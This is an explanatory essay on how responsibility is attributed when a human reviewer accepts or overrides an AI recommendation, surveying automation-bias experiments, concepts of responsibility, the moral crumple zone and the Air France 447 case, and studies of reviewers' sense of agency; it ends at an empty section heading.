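# Attributing responsibility when a human accepts or overrides an AI recommendation

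## Acceptance, override and the kinds of responsibility

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use AI systems that recommend decisions, such as declining a loan or refusing an insurance claim. A recommendation takes effect only after a person, the reviewer, has dealt with it. The reviewer's decision is an acceptance if it follows the recommendation and an override if it departs from it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and employs or directs the reviewer, and the developer is the organisation that built the system. When a reviewed decision harms someone, an auditor, a manager or a court may have to work out how much of it was the reviewer's doing, and they usually start with a log.

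In an invented case, a bank loan officer reviews 200 applications a day, each with an AI recommendation to approve or decline. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds per application. She declines one application, and the applicant complains. The bank discovers that the system had counted a debt the applicant had already repaid, although a letter confirming the repayment was in the file when she made the decision.

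The log for that decision holds the officer's name, a time and the word "accepted". A log built for regulators would hold somewhat more. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists an identifier for the AI system, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an identifier for the operator and any risk flags. From these an investigator can tell that the officer accepted this recommendation at this time, but not whether she opened the file, whether her screen showed the letter, whether she had formed a view before she saw the recommendation, or what consequences she would have faced for overriding it. Some of these gaps are easy to close. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running AI agents, the record of a human approval also includes the approver's authority, the information presented and any modifications.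 Her reasoning is harder to establish, and according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), verdicts drawn from records establish neither human intent nor legal responsibility.

### The four combinations

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. At the loan desk the combinations look like this:

| What the officer does | Harm | Blame it invites |
|---|---|---|
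| Accepts a right recommendation | None from error | None, and little credit |
| Accepts a wrong recommendation | A sound applicant goes without a loan, or the bank lends to someone who cannot repay | She was there to catch the error and missed it |
| Overrides a right recommendation | The same harms, which acceptance would have avoided | She had correct advice and ignored it |
| Overrides a wrong recommendation | None; she has prevented one | Usually none, though she may have to justify the departure |

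People can lose their jobs over the kind of case in the third row. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, describe how the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign in such a case. Many warning systems produce mostly false alarms, so a person who dismisses a warning may be acting sensibly on what they know, and it becomes clear only afterwards which warning mattered.

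A recommendation can be right on the evidence and still turn out badly. If five in a hundred borrowers of a certain kind default, and the bank accepts that risk, then approving all hundred is correct even though five of the loans will fail. If a loan officer had overridden a recommendation to decline one of those five, it would look as though she had ignored good advice.

A bank sees which borrowers default, but it never learns whether an applicant it declined would have repaid, so it discovers wrong declines mainly when someone complains. An officer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation to decline.

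In medicine the incentive can be the opposite. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues, according to MedTech Dive, that a doctor who gives nonstandard care on the advice of an AI system may be liable if the patient is injured, while the law protects a doctor who keeps to the standard of care. A doctor can then be safer rejecting unusual advice even when it is correct. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected this to change if AI became part of the standard of care.

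### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

There are at least two ways to arrive at a wrong acceptance, and the log entry is the same for both.

Rubber-stamping means accepting recommendations without an assessment that could have led to a different decision. Acceptance rates alone do not show whether this has happened. An officer who accepts 200 recommendations out of 200 may have checked every one and found nothing wrong, while a colleague who overrides three may have accepted the other 197 without checking them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) does not count pressing an approval button as supervision, and holds that supervisors need the power to reject or modify what the system recommends. An officer without that power is rubber-stamping even if she reads every recommendation carefully, because nothing she finds can change the outcome.

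Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook problems the system did not flag, despite available contrary evidence. Here the officer does assess the application. She may see the letter about the repaid debt and assume that the system took it into account, or she may never look for such a letter because the system raised no query. How often reviewers do this varies with the task and has to be measured by experiment. Because it can happen to a conscientious person with enough time, a bank cannot infer from a wrong acceptance that the officer was idle.

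### Four meanings of "responsible"

People arguing about the officer tend to misunderstand each other when one means that she caused the decline and another hears that she deserves punishment for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility", drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

*Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The bank's procedure requires the officer to check each application against its file. She has that responsibility whether or not anything goes wrong.

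*Causal responsibility* concerns what brought the outcome about. Porter and colleagues use a threshold test: something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The officer's signature is a cause under this test because no decline goes out without one. The system's error about the debt is also a cause, and the test does not rank the two. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, measured by how much the person's own contribution determined the result. If the officer would have signed whatever the system produced, her share is close to zero, even though her name is on the letter. The second approach is more useful to reviewers because nearly everyone who signs is a cause under the first.

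On this account, the less the officer checks, the smaller her causal share becomes. An officer who checks nothing has almost none, even though she may deserve blame because she didn't check.

*Moral responsibility* is about whether she deserves blame, which depends on what she could have known and done. If she had read the letter and signed the decline anyway to get home on time, most people would blame her. If the software had never displayed the letter, it is hard to see what they would blame her for.

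*Legal responsibility* means being liable to punishment or required to pay compensation, and someone can have it without having made a mistake. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a civil wrong that an employee commits at work. If the decline was such a wrong, the bank could owe the applicant money even if its managers had done everything properly.

Porter and colleagues propose a scheme in which being a cause is necessary for moral blame or legal liability but never sufficient for either. In vicarious liability, the employee's causal link meets this requirement. They mention an NHS England document that advises patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. An investigator can write that the officer's signature was one cause of the decline without deciding whether the officer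 is to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her two main cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447, which France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed almost second by second.

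On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At around 2:00 the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the sensors used to calculate airspeed. One co-pilot took the controls and raised the nose. The flight computers had meanwhile switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevent a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure for that failure.

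At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. Lowering the nose is the remedy for a stall, but the pilot flying kept raising it, and neither man mentioned the warning. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned at around 2:11:42. Within seconds the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse, because the computers are designed to discard their angle readings when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, and there is no warning without a valid angle. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The recording ends at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The flight data recorder stored about 1,300 parameters, but not the airspeed displayed in front of the pilot flying.

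The BEA's list of events includes the crew's wrong control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. It explained these errors by citing a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, a cockpit that did not clearly display the disagreement between airspeeds, and a stall warning that crews could easily misread. Airbus and Air France already knew of the trouble with the probes and had begun to replace them. The first aircraft received new probes on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off.

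Elish found that American news reports led with the pilots, and that a typical CNN story covered the known fault in the probes in its second half. She traces this partly to rules. US aviation regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while computers took over more and more of the flying. Under certification rules, an autopilot also counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. This one had done so, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject that kind of reasoning by elimination in *Unsafe at any AUC*, since accidents can happen when no single component has failed. Elish thinks the pilots had enough information to recover, but that years of automated flying had left them badly placed to use it.

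Her other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed the accident on human error in its headlines.

These cases show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is, because Elish chose famous accidents that illustrate it. She does not compare them with accidents in which people had just as little control but no automation was involved. Automation may therefore not be what draws the blame, and Elish herself notes that "pilot error" was a stock explanation long before computers flew airliners. Calling blame misplaced also requires an independent idea of the right share, which a narrative of an accident does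 not supply. Elish limits her claim to public perceptions, mostly American, and leaves legal liability aside.

Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the malfunction, and because the story broke almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Both reasons are plausible, but one case is weak evidence for them.

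Courts have since differed on who is responsible. Porter and colleagues recount that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. She had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although there were also well-documented engineering failures.

In the Flight 447 case, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported that the court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the city's appeal court, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Its summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), includes Airbus's failure to keep airlines informed and Air France's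 inadequate training. The judges held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and they rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone were to blame. News reports such as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quoted the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which goes further than the summary does. The judgment is not final, as Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases.

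Office workers may have to answer for an AI system's decisions, although they don't have to take over from a failing machine within seconds, as a pilot might. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. Where the AI system made the decision, for instance on a loan, the worker became what the researchers call an "explainer-of-record", who had to justify to the customer a decision made by someone else's software. The workers wanted to be able to override the system when it missed something about the customer's circumstances. The researchers chose the interviewees as contrasting cases and did not speak to managers or customers, so the study describes this position but does not show how many loan officers are in it.

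## How often people accept wrong recommendations

When the loan officer signed the wrong decline, she made an error of commission, which means following bad advice. An error of omission means overlooking a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. If the bank's system also screened documents for forgery, the officer would make an error of omission by missing a forged payslip that the system had failed to flag.

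Omissions are hard to attribute to the software, because people also overlook forged payslips without it. An experimenter has to give the same cases to people with and without the software and count how many each group misses. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka did this with 80 students and a simple flight simulator.

In Skitka's experiment, students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though Skitka had told them that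 the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

The aided students still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. A deployer can therefore have a good reason to use a system even if it leads reviewers into errors they would not have made alone.

### Engine fires and mammograms

An early and much-cited aviation study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), compared two electronic checklists with the traditional paper one. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots using the automated checklist shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using the paper checklist.

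The comparison group also had an aid, though a less automated one, and a quarter of those pilots still shut down the wrong engine. Greater automation can account for the 50-point difference between the groups, but not for the full 75% error rate among pilots with the more automated aid. Mosier and colleagues suggested that crews gather less information when they rely on a checklist's report of the aircraft's state instead of checking the aircraft's own systems.

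In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
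|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides. The figures in the last column are minimum catch rates, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category but choose another wrong one. The radiologists did not also read the mammograms without AI, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 they would have misread anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

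In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms on their own. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The system missed a cancer in 14 cases. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

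In another 14 cases, the system marked areas on mammograms that showed no cancer. Readers still correctly cleared more of these cases with the AI than without it, a median of 39% compared with 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided and only two did with the AI, although it had placed three prompts on the images. The prompts had scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured readers.

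Some of the 32-point fall may have nothing to do with the AI. Everyone read without AI first, and if readers recalled fewer women in the second round for some other reason, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

How often people accept wrong AI recommendations varies a good deal between studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. Much lower figures usually use a different denominator. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of diseased neck arteries, 33 of 800 readings by junior physicians (4.1%) went from right to wrong with AI help. The 800 include all the readings on which the AI was right, so 4.1% is not the share of wrong advice that the physicians followed. Their most common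 error fell from 88 readings to 21 with AI help.

People also accept wrong recommendations from other people, sometimes more often than from an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who checked a first reading by either an AI system or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI as if it came from a colleague.

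### The heart-sound trial

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system begins to fail. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten.

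The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its recommendations were actually right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% in the last block. In that block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation meant giving the correct one, so participants accepted 42% of the recommendations in the last block. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

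Half of the participants gave a first judgement before the AI recommendation appeared and could revise it afterwards. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. Schlicker and colleagues expected the participants who judged first to catch more of the AI's errors, but over the whole trial they were no more accurate than the others. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, that 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

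Participants' first judgements of the sounds did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, but they gave up right answers after seeing wrong recommendations. Their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves first.

A hospital's system would probably fail less abruptly than this one, which might make the fault harder to spot. Doctors there could also examine the patient and check other test results, which the participants could not do.

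### Whether judging first helps

Many people still recommend making a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output. He considers this the easiest protection against anchoring, the pull of an answer one has already seen.

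*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, found that accuracy dropped steeply when the AI's predictions were wrong. It cites two earlier papers as preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that participants tended to follow wrong advice less often when they did not get the AI's advice alongside the task from the start. But they also used right advice less often, because they rejected it or never saw it, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

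Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the system is right. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the catch rate, and *u* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. If there are only two possible answers, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose that when people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, the share of wrong recommendations they correct rises by 20 percentage points, and the share of right recommendations they wrongly override rises by 5. If the system is right 70% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5). If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by 3.75 points (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5). A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy if the errors prevented are missed cancers and the errors added are unnecessary follow-up scans.

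This arithmetic cannot explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, which contained no correct advice to reject. The problem there was that participants could change their answers, and did. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tested a method that combines independent answers from the person and the AI. On all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than having a person accept or reject the AI's advice. A bank using such a method would need a way to settle disagreements, such as sending them to a second officer, which takes staff time.

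The AI's answer has to be independent too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The trial was too small to distinguish 82% from 85%, but the group that saw the analysis first scored clearly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

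In the judge-first group, the AI received the clinician's answer before producing its own analysis. In a sample of these cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. When the AI repeats a clinician's diagnoses, it is a weak check on them. Because the AI working alone scored 87%, clinicians usually gained by following it, so the trial is a poor test of whether judging first protects people from wrong advice. Even so, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after clinicians consulted the AI and rose in 52.

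Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation seems most promising where the AI does not see that judgement and the reviewer cannot simply drop it. Whether or not it improves accuracy, the record can also help an investigator by showing when a reviewer changed their mind.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong form, which they associate with misplaced trust, the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. The loan officer would show the weak form if she never looked for the letter, and the strong form if she read it and deferred anyway. Participants in the heart-sound trial who abandoned a correct first judgement come closer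 to the strong form.

Too much trust cannot explain every case. Students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events it didn't announce. They had probably come to rely on its announcements instead of watching the gauges.

An officer with 2 minutes and 24 seconds per application cannot read every file closely. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. On that view, an investigator should look at whoever set the workload before deciding that the officer was biased. Lighter workloads would not eliminate automation bias, however, since they also cite a review that found it in people who had only one task to do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to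 verify.

**Rarity of errors.** If the bank's system is wrong once in 200 applications, the officer will meet about one error a day. Checking carefully is hard to sustain when 199 of 200 checks find no error. Experiments seldom use such low error rates because they need enough errors to analyze. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of Taib and colleagues' cases, and half of the cases in the heart-sound trial. Reviewers in ordinary work may be less alert than these volunteers, but they also have more time to learn where their system tends to fail.

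The format of an AI's explanation can affect how people use its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, perhaps because this gave them more to check against the images. When the model listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations in general do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

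Overriding a recommendation takes effort, and at work it may also mean justifying oneself to a manager. If a bank requires a written reason for every override but none for an acceptance, a tired officer has one more reason to accept. The closest experimental evidence concerns rewards. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for accuracy became more likely to override AI advice, but the money did less to restore their willingness to withhold judgement. In one comparison without the added stakes, participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Higher stakes raised the 1% only to 7%. The study didn't measure what employees risk by overriding, but it suggests that acceptance depends partly on incentives, which the deployer can change.

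Experience does not always protect people from accepting wrong recommendations. It helped the radiologists in the 2023 experiment but made no difference in the heart-sound trial. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Overriding good advice

Reviewers also reject recommendations that are right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. When the cardiologists worked alone, their misdiagnosis rate for severe cases was 20.6%. The AI flagged every severe case, but the rate improved only slightly with its help. Most of the errors involved patients whose pressure difference across the valve was unusually low for such severe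 disease, and the cardiologists kept making these errors despite correct prompts. They had some reason for caution, since the AI also flagged some moderate cases.

Participants also overrode correct recommendations in the first block of the heart-sound trial. They would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, but they averaged 81%. They must have overridden between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one.

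One reason people override correct recommendations is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgement. For example, a loan officer who remembers a borrower repaying a loan that the system had advised declining may start to override correct advice to decline. Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect.

Berger attributes the weakness of the usual arrangement to people's limited ability to tell right advice from wrong. If that is correct, warning the loan officer to be more sceptical would make her override more wrong recommendations, but also more right ones. To catch more of the wrong ones while overriding fewer of the right ones, she needs information that helps her tell them apart, such as the letter in the file, and enough time to read it.

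## How reviewers' own sense of agency and responsibility changes

Even with the letter on her screen and time to read it, the loan officer has less reason to look if she regards the decision as the system's. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that accountability could erode if decision support weakened people's sense of being moral agents. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but the feeling may affect how carefully a reviewer works.

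### Ratings and time estimates

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much they felt in control or how much they caused the result. However, people may adjust these explicit ratings to look good, for example by playing down their part in a bad result.

Another measure, intentional binding, uses time estimates instead of asking people whether they felt in control. A person presses a key, hears a tone after a short delay, and estimates the delay. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the original finding that people judged the gap between movement and tone to be shorter than it was when they moved deliberately, and longer when the movement was involuntary. If someone estimates a 500-millisecond gap as 380 milliseconds, the binding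 is 120 milliseconds. Researchers usually take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Limerick and colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency, which accompanies an action before any reflection, from the judgement of agency, which is a considered view of who did what. Binding is meant to measure the feeling, and ratings are meant to measure the judgement.

Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, cite a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed the same compression of time when they only watched a copy of their own arm press a button. The paper also cites work in which binding grew with the probability that one event had caused the other. People may therefore perceive two events as closer together in time because they see them as cause and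 effect, whether or not they intended anything.

In Woolford and Suzuki's own experiment, people moved a cursor to a virtual button either alone, with a computer partner or with another person. Binding did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although people who shared the cursor had less control over it. People who reported more agency showed stronger binding, but only when their partner was human. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effects of their movements. A change in binding is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer's sense of control unless the reviewer's ratings of agency also change.

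### Four levels of automation in a flight simulator

The ratings and the binding did change together in an experiment by Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise steered a simulated aircraft around other traffic. The system always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
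|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. At the end of each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and rated their own causal role lower. The third level is the closest to accepting an AI recommendation, because the system has prepared everything and the person presses a button to carry it out. Participants pressed the same button at the lowest level, so the press cannot explain the difference. Berberian and colleagues suggest that choosing and preparing an action contribute to the sense of agency. If so, a loan officer who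 only approves decisions would feel less agency over them than one who worked them out herself.

The binding results are open to doubt. Binding did not vary significantly with automation at the shortest delay, although other studies had found weaker binding at longer delays. Participants who had just worked out a heading may also have had less attention for timing the message, which could have shortened their estimates without changing how much control they felt. The ratings are easier to interpret but less surprising, since participants who had done less said they had caused less.

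In an earlier study of hiring, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people who saw an automated ranking before looking at the applicants' details were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability than people who saw it afterwards. Asking reviewers for their own judgement first may therefore help them feel that a decision is theirs, even where it does not make them more accurate.

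Automation can also strengthen the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game in which the computer ignored only the player's wrong commands. When a delay made the game very difficult, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. They had less control but presumably got the result they wanted more often. A reviewer whose system usually produces good results might also feel in charge of decisions she hardly influences.

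### Cadets as drone operators

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, asked military cadets to play drone operators on a battlefield and decide whether to attack, depending on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI support, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally hard situations.

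Binding was stronger in the morally hard trials than in the others, while the cadets rated their own responsibility lower when they worked with either AI. The first result compares hard decisions with easier ones, and the second compares decisions made with and without AI, so together they do not show that the cadets felt more in control but admitted to less responsibility. A cadet could feel more involved in a hard decision than in an easy one, and still feel less responsible for both when an AI was advising.

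The same team's pilot study is a better test of whether the two measures diverge. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) gave 31 Belgian cadets three levels of software support. At the lowest level, the software marked the area around the target in which an attack might kill allies. At the middle level it also displayed a risk score, and at the highest it recommended whether to attack. In the hard trials, five allies would die if the cadet held fire, while attacking put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk.

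On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets' average rating of their own responsibility fell from 84 to 72 to 59 as support increased. The drop from 72 to 59 was not statistically significant on its own. Neither binding nor the share of trials in which they attacked changed significantly.

One explanation is that ratings and binding reflect different processes. Ratings may draw on the social situation, including an adviser who could share the blame, while binding depends more on the act itself. Salatino and colleagues also suggest that the levels may have been too similar to affect binding, because the cadets pressed the same keys at every level. If Woolford and Suzuki are right, the difference needs little explanation, because advice about whether to attack has no obvious effect on how well a cadet can predict a tone after a keypress.

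In the pilot, binding was weaker in the morally hard trials, the opposite of the later result. A programming flaw may explain the difference. The three delays before the tone may not have been equally common in each type of trial, and a larger share of long delays in the hard trials would have looked like weaker binding. The flaw does not affect the comparison between levels of support, because the program used each delay equally often at every level.

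In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers to rate their responsibility after each decision. On the same scale, the average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Time pressure also lowered the ratings slightly, from 73.3 with a 15-second limit to 70.8 with a four-second limit. Felt responsibility fell with AI advice in all three studies, but in this one the drop was only about 3% of the scale, and participants still considered themselves largely responsible.

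An investigator cannot use intentional binding to measure how much agency a reviewer felt in a past decision. The reviewer would have to estimate a very short delay immediately after acting, but an applicant may learn of a decline days later. The investigator must therefore rely on the reviewer's own account, which she gives knowing how the decision turned out.

### When only one option is left

An AI system can also limit a person's choices. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe for some groups, so participants could select from six, four, two or one, depending on their group.

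The AI never removed the right action when there was one. In the last video, every option led to a crash, although some looked plausible, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience a failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Only participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six actions. Participants with one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they understood it less. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ either, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.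 It is therefore unclear whether participants who felt less responsible themselves also judged the AI differently.

Pagliari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the sense of agency declined in steps as the number of options fell from many to a moderate number to one. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility for a crash, which may not change in the same way as the sense of agency. They also chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small decline between six options and two.

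Participants with two useless options felt more responsible for the last crash than participants with one, even though nobody could have prevented it. A deployer could therefore keep its reviewers feeling responsible by giving them options that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not count as human oversight.

Participants with one action could technically reject it, and did so in 22 of about 700 decisions, but rejecting it did nothing to save the drone. A loan officer who can turn a decline into an approval has two real options. If she can only send the application back to the same system, she is closer to the one-action group.

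In the first nine videos, the one-action group also made better decisions than the others, as expected, since their only available action was the right one. Reducing the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. Performance therefore improved only when the options were reduced to one, which was also when people began to feel less responsible. An AI that sometimes removed the right action would have caused crashes that this group could not prevent, and the experiment does not show how responsible people would feel for those crashes.

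### Using AI to shed responsibility

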